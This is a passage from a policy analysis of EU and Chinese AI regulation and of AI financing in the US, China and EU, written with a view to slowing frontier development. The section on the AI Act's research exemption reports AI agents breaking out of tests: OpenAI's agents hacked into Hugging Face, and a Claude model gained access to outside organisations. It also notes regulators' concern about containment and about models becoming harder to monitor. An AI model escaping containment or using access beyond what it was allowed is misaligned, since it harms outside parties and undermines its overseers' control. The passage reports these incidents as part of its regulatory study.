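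Withdrawing a model from the European market would protect Europeans from some of its uses, but the effect on the speed of AI development would be indirect and probably small. The weights would stay in American data centres, and the laboratory could still sell the model elsewhere and use it to help build the next one. Losing European customers would reduce the money available for future training runs, but investors could make up the difference. Mistral and Chinese developers could pick up those customers if their own models passed the AI Office's tests. The US government would probably object to a withdrawal, since it already opposes international AI regulation on the grounds that it harms innovation.

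An open-weight model would be harder to deal with, because the AI Office would have to act before the developer published the weights. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have had twelve days from the launch. The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 and was still assessing the answers in early December, so it would have to work several times faster to evaluate such a model and prevent the release of its weights.

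If the imaginary laboratory were in Paris, European courts could enforce a fine more easily, but the Act would still contain no clear power to stop a training run. Europe's strongest leverage over training comes from the Dutch government's export licensing of ASML's lithography machines, which is separate from the Act.

### The research exemption and the first inquiry

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market, or to models that exist only for scientific research. These exemptions cover university projects and failed prototypes, but also the stage at which a frontier developer first finds out what its new model can do.

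In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing gained access to three outside organisations. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act.

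The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office was asking, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

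In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had announced no fine and no withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the Act.

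The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. Including development would have very little effect if nothing before release counted. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

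The Commission's argument is stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test than if nobody outside the company had yet used it, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and an agent's escape from a simulated test doesn't fit that description well.

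If the courts uphold the Commission's reading, the AI Office could penalise careless testing and require better containment, which might slow the work before a release. It still couldn't order a company to train less. If the companies win, the Act will have little effect on a frontier model until its developer decides to sell it.

### The amendment of July 2026

The EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules on uses of AI while the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules on models. The Commission had proposed the change, called the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in November 2025. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, so accounts give different dates for its adoption. The regulation is dated 8 July. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties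 would have started.

Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, sixteen months later than planned. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

The Commission argues that without the delay, companies would have had to follow rules before anyone had told them how. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical standards by April 2025, but missed that deadline and a later one. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as the single contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. The amendment's preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to these delays and says the changes don't reduce protection.

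Critics call the amendment deregulation. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups described the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also proposed weakening data protection law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That judgement covers much more than AI, but parts of the amendment support it. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must only take measures to support this. The delay to the high-risk requirements can also last much longer than sixteen months. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting those requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

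In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a shorter delay for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. By contrast, Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that the Commission was failing to keep pace with AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Other members have proposed adding rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

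The Commission is right that a company can't build a product to a standard that doesn't exist yet, but people whose job applications these systems reject will wait longer for protection. The amendment changes little for frontier development because it leaves Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties of model providers, as they were. It also strengthens the AI Office, which becomes the main supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office's powers over those products include on-site inspections and periodic penalties.

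The amendment also adds two prohibitions, both in force since 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes. One bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other bans those that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The prohibitions cover selling and using these systems, but according to the preamble they "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

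### Do the rules spread beyond Europe?

A law that covers only European sales could still slow development elsewhere if companies follow it everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies want access to the EU's large market, and when running separate versions of a product costs too much, they apply the EU's rules worldwide. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers around the world. Other governments may copy the EU's rules once companies follow them worldwide.

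Developers of frontier models can easily offer a model in some countries and not in others. In July 2024 Meta withheld its image-handling Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded companies and individuals based there. Meta's main worry in 2024 was data protection law, but a developer that dislikes an AI Office decision under the AI Act could just as easily block European users and carry on elsewhere.

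The American order led Anthropic to shut down worldwide in June 2026 because complying would have required sorting customers by nationality, which was impractical. Sorting customers by country is routine, so a European withdrawal would probably not extend beyond Europe.

Training and testing are harder to divide by region, because a company usually trains a frontier model once and protects one set of weights. If OpenAI improved its containment to satisfy the AI Office, users in Texas would benefit as much as users in Spain. A Brussels effect is therefore most likely here. Most leading American developers signed the Code of Practice, which is some evidence of that effect, but the code partly turned what these companies were already doing into formal commitments. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, months before the EU adopted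 the Act. It would be better evidence if a developer changed its testing worldwide after the AI Office asked it to, and the Commission's November questions about changed practices may reveal such a case.

Other governments have copied the Act only in part. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts special duties on "high-impact" uses and on models above a compute threshold. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called the Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI. Yet *The New York Times* concluded in September, after more than 20 interviews, that the Act had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale, slowed by fears about competitiveness and by a lack of staff and money. The same article reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because doing so could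 harm Europe if other countries didn't follow.

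## China: approval before release and state direction of industry

Chinese regulators check a chatbot before the public can use it, which neither American nor European law requires. Under this procedure, called filing, the provider of a public AI service registers it with the regulator and passes a security assessment. Filing mostly concerns what a chatbot tells its users, and it doesn't limit the size or capability of the models a company can train. The government also wants AI in use across nearly the whole economy by 2030, so officials have good reason to approve services quickly.

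### How a chatbot gets through filing

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, issued them with six other central government bodies. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice, that phrase covers nearly every public chatbot.

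Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model and wants to offer it as a chatbot. It starts by assessing itself against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and wrong answers in fields such as medicine. The company then has three things to test:

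- **Training data.** The company samples each source and can't use one if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96 percent must be clean.
- **Answers.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and updates it every month. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk.
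- **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse and 500 that it should answer. According to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions, testers sample 300 from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of the legitimate ones.

The legitimate questions must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The 90 percent pass rate is fairly lenient, since a chatbot could give bad answers to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. That rate would be alarming for questions about making a biological weapon, but the list has no entry for weapons, hacking or a model escaping human control, although officials could stretch "endangering national security" to cover some of these.

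The company sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's Beijing office. Officials there review the documents, test the chatbot and pass the application to the central CAC, which makes the final decision. The Beijing office has cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but the CAC can refuse a filing, so the process is in effect an approval. A business that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed can register with the local office instead.

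The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC approved nearly 500 services in those ten months, more than in all of 2025. Its announcements list only approvals, so outsiders can't tell how many chatbots the process has stopped or changed.

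If a provider breaks the rules after launch, regulators can order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to suspend the service. It's less clear how strictly they apply the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the tougher requirements are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

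### What the rules don't reach

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it to help build the next one without filing anything. The CAC's draft of April 2023 had no such exemption. The final text, which the planning, science and industry ministries also signed, added it that July.

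If a model later goes on sale, its training data must come from lawful sources, and the provider must explain those data and its algorithms to inspectors on request. But the measures have no compute threshold like California's or the EU's, and a company doesn't have to tell the CAC about a large training run. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, the filing rules wouldn't apply, although laws against hacking would.

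Ethics review starts earlier, and a committee could reject a project before training begins. Since December 2023 companies and universities have had to submit some sensitive research to an ethics committee, and outside experts must also review certain highly autonomous systems. Regulators added AI-specific rules in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The industry ministry is also organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities, as Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). But the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research, so it is unlikely to stop a company determined to go ahead.

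### From labels to frontier risks

Chinese regulators tend to write a new rule for each new use of AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces these rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to AI companions in 2026. The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check user uploads for these labels. The companion rule took effect in July 2026 and bans virtual partners for minors.

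The CAC can enforce such rules on a large scale. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Most of this enforcement concerned content and licensing, which officials have policed online for decades.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first version to mention AI. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It doesn't require a permit to train AI models.

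Officials have written about more extreme risks mainly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, AI that escapes human control, and flaws that spread through open-source models. It comes from the national standards committee responsible for the chatbot standard, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The committee published version 3.0 in September 2026. In the same month, the regulator itself warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A 90-page report from a major standards body, also from 2026, maps 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards.

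Observers disagree about how seriously officials take these risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese officials had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, even as they gave AI a larger role in economic growth. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after its researchers attended a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, is more skeptical. It says that the authorities still focus on politically sensitive content, and that laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts the danger of losing control of AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. The regulator's September warning is more recent than any of these sources, so opinion may be shifting,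 but the warning has not yet led to a binding limit on model capabilities.

### Why China still has no general AI law

A national plan from 2017 called for a preliminary framework of AI laws by 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its agenda for 2023 and again for 2024, but the draft was missing from the 2025 schedule. Tan (2026), in *China's AI Regulation Shift*, explains this as a choice to stay flexible, though it leaves gaps and contradictions between rules. A ministry can issue "interim measures" within months and revise them when the technology changes, while a law must go through the legislature, usually in three readings. A general law would probably also force the leadership to decide which ministry is in charge.

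A bill that disappears from a schedule can still be adopted later. Rules on protecting children online went on and off the plans repeatedly before the government adopted them, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council promised in May 2026 to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, repeated the promise on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but it did not pass an AI law.

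It is far from certain that a general law would slow AI development. *Outlook*, a magazine of the state news agency, presents local AI legislation as a way to explore options for national rules. Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft ordinances in July, both with "promotion" in their titles. The ministry that now speaks most often for the national law is also responsible for growth.

### "AI Plus" and the ministries behind it

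In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but does not specify how to measure it. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, repeats much of this, sometimes almost word for word, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

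The five-year plan also contains more on safety than the previous one. It calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with early warning and emergency response, but the only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It also mentions "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence, though whether that amounts to racing for superintelligence is a separate question.

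These targets might conflict less with a slowdown than they appear to, because they measure how widely people use AI, and a factory or a hospital can adopt a model that already exists. A halt to larger training runs would leave most of AI Plus intact for some years, whereas a ban on deploying agents would wreck it. Chinese leaders would probably find it easier to accept a cap on frontier training than broad limits on use. The industry would still lose some growth under a cap, because better and cheaper models make more uses worthwhile.

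Responsibility for AI is spread over many bodies, and each could hold back something different:

| Body | Main work on AI | What it could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, filing | A public service |
| NDRC | Economic planning, computing network | New data centres |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry, telecoms, technical standards | Cloud and telecoms operators |
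| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, ethics rules | State-funded projects |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Crime, espionage | Staff or equipment, in a criminal or security case |

The split between growth and security also exists within individual ministries. The industry ministry promotes AI in factories, but in March 2026 its then minister, Li Lecheng, particularly stressed keeping AI under human control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the bodies with authority lack the specialised staff to evaluate frontier models. Only the Communist Party's top leadership could order a halt to a dangerous type of training, and the ministries would then need outside experts, some of them from the laboratories themselves, to determine which training runs the order covered.

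### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, mainly for commercial reasons. A bank in Germany or Brazil may not want to send its data to a company in Beijing, but it can run a Chinese model on its own servers. American export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, and users who run a model themselves don't use the developer's chips. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it customers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, and that publishing helps attract talented staff.

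Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese open-source models in his 2026 work report and promised further support. In July the NDRC counted more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models depend a little less on American ones.

But not every model is open. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at first, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. A company that has caught up with its rivals has more to lose by giving away its best model, so companies could release fewer open models even without a government order.

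Published weights would weaken a later halt. If Beijing stopped all frontier training tomorrow, that would hold back the next Chinese model, but anyone abroad with enough chips could continue to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The earlier a halt came, the less capable the model others could build on would be.

The filing requirement is a doubtful tool for stopping developers from publishing model weights. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the mainland public, and a file on a foreign website does not clearly count as one. The CAC could still press a developer informally, because a company that runs a chatbot in China needs the regulator's goodwill. The export list that the commerce ministry drafted in October 2026 could give officials a firmer legal basis, but it exempts technology that is already public. A promise to stop publishing weights would be easy to check because anyone can see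 a new release, while secret training is much harder to detect.

### Could Beijing stop its laboratories?

The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence for the view that an authoritarian government can simply order its AI companies to stop. On 3 November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. At about $34 billion, the sale would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, Ma's other company, 18.2 billion yuan. That July they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores within days of its listing in New York, and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, laid off about 60,000 people.

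None of these companies stopped the government in court. Chinese regulators can also question executives, delay licences and tell state-owned banks not to lend. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller than Alibaba was in 2020, and it's hard to imagine either of them openly defying the leadership.

But the crackdown had limits. Investors lost more than a trillion dollars, private companies hired less, and the economy slowed, partly because of the property slump and COVID-19 lockdowns. By the end of 2022 the leadership was promising to support the internet companies it had targeted. Some tutoring continued underground, often at higher prices.

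Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to AI training, because both need warehouses full of chips and a great deal of electricity. In May 2021 the State Council called for a crackdown, and provinces closed mining farms within weeks. Researchers at Cambridge University recorded China's share of worldwide mining falling from more than two-fifths that spring to zero in July. By the following January it had recovered to about a fifth. Some miners had probably kept running and hidden their locations.

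Local officials helped at least one of them. Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity from 2017 to 2021, and had staff falsify statistics to hide what the power was for. The company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023, for this and for taking bribes. The central government punished him severely, but only after the company had been running for about four years, so the case can support either side of the argument.

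Local governments have similar motives to protect AI companies. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasts of the number of models that have passed filing, treating a safety check as a measure of industrial success. Shanghai offers companies vouchers for computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Heilongjiang and Hainan also have AI Plus plans, though neither is a centre of AI research. Officials who have spent money on a data centre will want it to be used. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman had to warn against everyone rushing to build computing centres at once, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*.

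Frontier training would still be harder to hide than Bitcoin mining. Miners can scatter their machines among small sites, but a large training run normally needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Only a few Chinese companies operate computing clusters of that size, and the government could put inspectors in them. It would be much easier to conceal smaller experiments, research on better training methods, and runs on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

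China's top leaders could therefore probably stop the largest training runs at the country's best-known laboratories within weeks if they wanted to. Getting dozens of developers and their local backers to comply for several years would be much harder, especially if economic growth slowed or American companies carried on. The leaders could also end the halt just as abruptly, since no court or independent legislature could make them keep to it. A foreign government that slowed its own companies in return would be relying on the judgement of a few people in Beijing.

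## Who pays for AI in each system

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. ByteDance and Alibaba, probably the largest private spenders in China, planned about $41 billion a year between them, and the EU hasn't yet chosen who will build its biggest AI computing sites. These sums affect the prospects for a slowdown, because people who have paid for a data centre need it to earn money. At 7 yuan and 0.87 euros to the dollar, the main sources of money compare as follows:

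| Source of money | Amount for 2026 | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| US: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Over $515 billion spent by September |
| China: ByteDance and Alibaba | About $41 billion | Company plans; Alibaba's part is a three-year average |
| China: Bank of China's support for AI | About $29 billion | Average of a five-year target |
| China: national venture capital guidance fund | About $7 billion | Average of a twenty-year target |
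| EU: AI gigafactories | Almost nothing | About $35 billion announced, no builders chosen |

The rows don't add up to national totals, since companies also spend money that they borrowed from banks or raised from funds.

### The United States: company cash, then debt

The four American companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their total for the year will be nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud business, and the rest includes warehouses.

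Until 2026 these companies could pay for most of their building from profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists bond sales in 2026 of about $99 billion by Amazon, $80 billion by Google's parent Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle. Microsoft sold none. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that estimates of AI-related borrowing this year range from $368 billion for the safer bonds alone to more than $680 billion, depending on which borrowers and types of debt they include.

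The highest figure comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November the Fed also counted more than $3 trillion in commitments that seven large technology companies don't list as debt in their accounts. These include leases on data centres that haven't opened, guarantees, and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A company that joined a halt would still owe most of this money.

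Venture capital is harder to count. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. But Amazon provided only $15 billion of its $50 billion up front and made the rest conditional. OpenAI also buys cloud services from Amazon and chips from Nvidia, so some of the money returns to the investors. Adding venture capital to capital spending would count that money twice.

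Stock listings have brought in less. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to larger companies, raised $1.5 billion in New York in March 2025. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reported that a share sale by Firmus, a data-centre company, met weak demand in October 2026.

Lenders expect fixed payments on fixed dates, even if AI revenue falls short. That makes it costly to hold back a finished model for a year.

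Shareholders also want revenue, but they don't always want more spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October, erasing $500 billion in market value, after its results missed forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent that week, after it reported 48 percent sales growth at its cloud unit and cut its spending forecast by $5 billion. Investors would therefore probably dislike a delayed release much more than a cap on training. Some might even welcome a cap that bound every competitor, because the companies could spend less without falling behind.

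### AI's part in American growth

AI's contribution to economic growth gives American politicians their own reason to keep the investment going. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could be driving about a third of the country's growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported a November estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth. That is roughly consistent with the one-third figure, since the government's first estimate put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Spending on information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent in the same release, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

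These estimates probably overstate how much American output would fall in a halt. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If Google buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and American GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that spending on computers and software and imports of computers and chips had roughly equal and opposite effects on third-quarter growth. Cancelled orders would therefore hurt Taiwanese and South Korean factories badly. American builders would also lose work, because data centres have to be built on site.

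Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that AI companies are taking construction workers and other resources from the rest of the economy. Investment in other commercial buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and some of it could recover during a halt. But Baker also attributes the recent strength of consumer spending to rising share prices. If a halt made those prices fall steeply, households with no connection to the industry would lose savings, and a president would have to answer for the losses.

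### China: platforms, guidance funds and state banks

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, best known abroad for TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of $18 billion a year. Bank of America forecast that Chinese AI investment, including government money, would total $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025. That is about an eighth of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026, though Chinese spending has probably grown since. American chip restrictions limit how much Chinese companies can usefully spend.

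The Chinese government invests largely through **guidance funds**. A central or local government puts in some of the money and invites state companies, banks and private investors to add the rest. The fund's managers then buy stakes in companies in industries the government wants to develop. The largest such fund for chips, the third phase of the "Big Fund", started in 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). A 60 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) fund for AI followed in January 2025, and in December 2025 the government launched a national venture capital fund that aims to raise about 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) over twenty years.

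These headline figures are a poor guide to spending in any one year, because investors pay in registered capital gradually and managers then need time to invest it. The funds also influence private investment. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2024 that Chinese government funds invest in more parts of the country than private funds do, and that private investors tend to follow them.

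Bank of China, one of the big state-owned banks, promised in January 2025 to provide 1 trillion yuan to AI companies and their suppliers over five years. Local governments subsidise running costs. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025. The stock market plays a smaller part. Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax together raised about $1.2 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

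A state bank can extend a loan when a borrower can't pay, so a Chinese data centre could survive a halt longer than an American one with similar debts. More of the resistance to a halt would come from local officials, whose careers depend partly on growth and who want the sites they subsidised to stay busy. The central government can override them by telling state banks and funds to stop financing new sites. This would restrain ByteDance less, because it can fund much of its building from its own profits.

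### The European Union: plans and rented computers

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion ($230 billion) from all sources. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of it over five years. The EU earmarked €20 billion for AI gigafactories, large computing sites where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. An early call for ideas drew 76 proposals from companies that said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, cautioned that not all the proposals would materialise, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*.

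The formal competition opened on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion in public funding for as many as seven sites and expects at least €20 billion from private investors, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). The whole programme would cost about as much as the four American companies spent in fifteen days of the third quarter.

Most of the public money for the AI gigafactories will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs the competition. In November EuroHPC JU moved the main deadline to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The first sites may not open until the second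 half of 2028. For now Europe has publicly funded supercomputers and 19 smaller "AI factories", along with private projects such as the data centre near Paris for which Mistral borrowed $830 million in March.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Member states would set aside zones where developers get permits faster, and public bodies would have to buy cloud services that meet minimum standards of independence from foreign governments. The proposal provides for only 25 staff, 15 of whom already work for the Commission, so private companies would have to pay for nearly all the building. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

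Most European businesses rent their computing from abroad. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent of the EU cloud market, according to the Commission, and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Von der Leyen has presented this dependence as an advantage, arguing in September 2026 that Europe could get the most value from AI without developing the frontier technology itself (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

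A European carmaker, like a Chinese factory, could accept a cap on new training runs, but it would object to losing the American model it already rents. A slowdown before 2028 would also leave few gigafactory investors with idle equipment. Once the sites open, their owners will need paying customers, so European governments will find it harder to agree to a halt.

### What an idle data centre costs

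Suppose a company builds a data centre for $50 billion and writes it off over five years, at $10 billion a year. A government then orders a six-month halt. The idle site loses $5 billion of book value and earns nothing. If the company borrowed half the money at 7.2 percent, a rate that some American data-centre developers have had to pay, it also owes $0.9 billion in interest for those six months. It saves some money on electricity.

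Five years is a short life for a whole site. Google says that 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. If the site's spending is split the same way and its buildings last twenty years, the six-month loss is about $3.1 billion. The loss could exceed $5 billion if much better chips come out during the halt. If the order stops only training, the company can use the machines to serve customers and may lose very little.

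Who pays depends on who owns the site and who has promised to use it:

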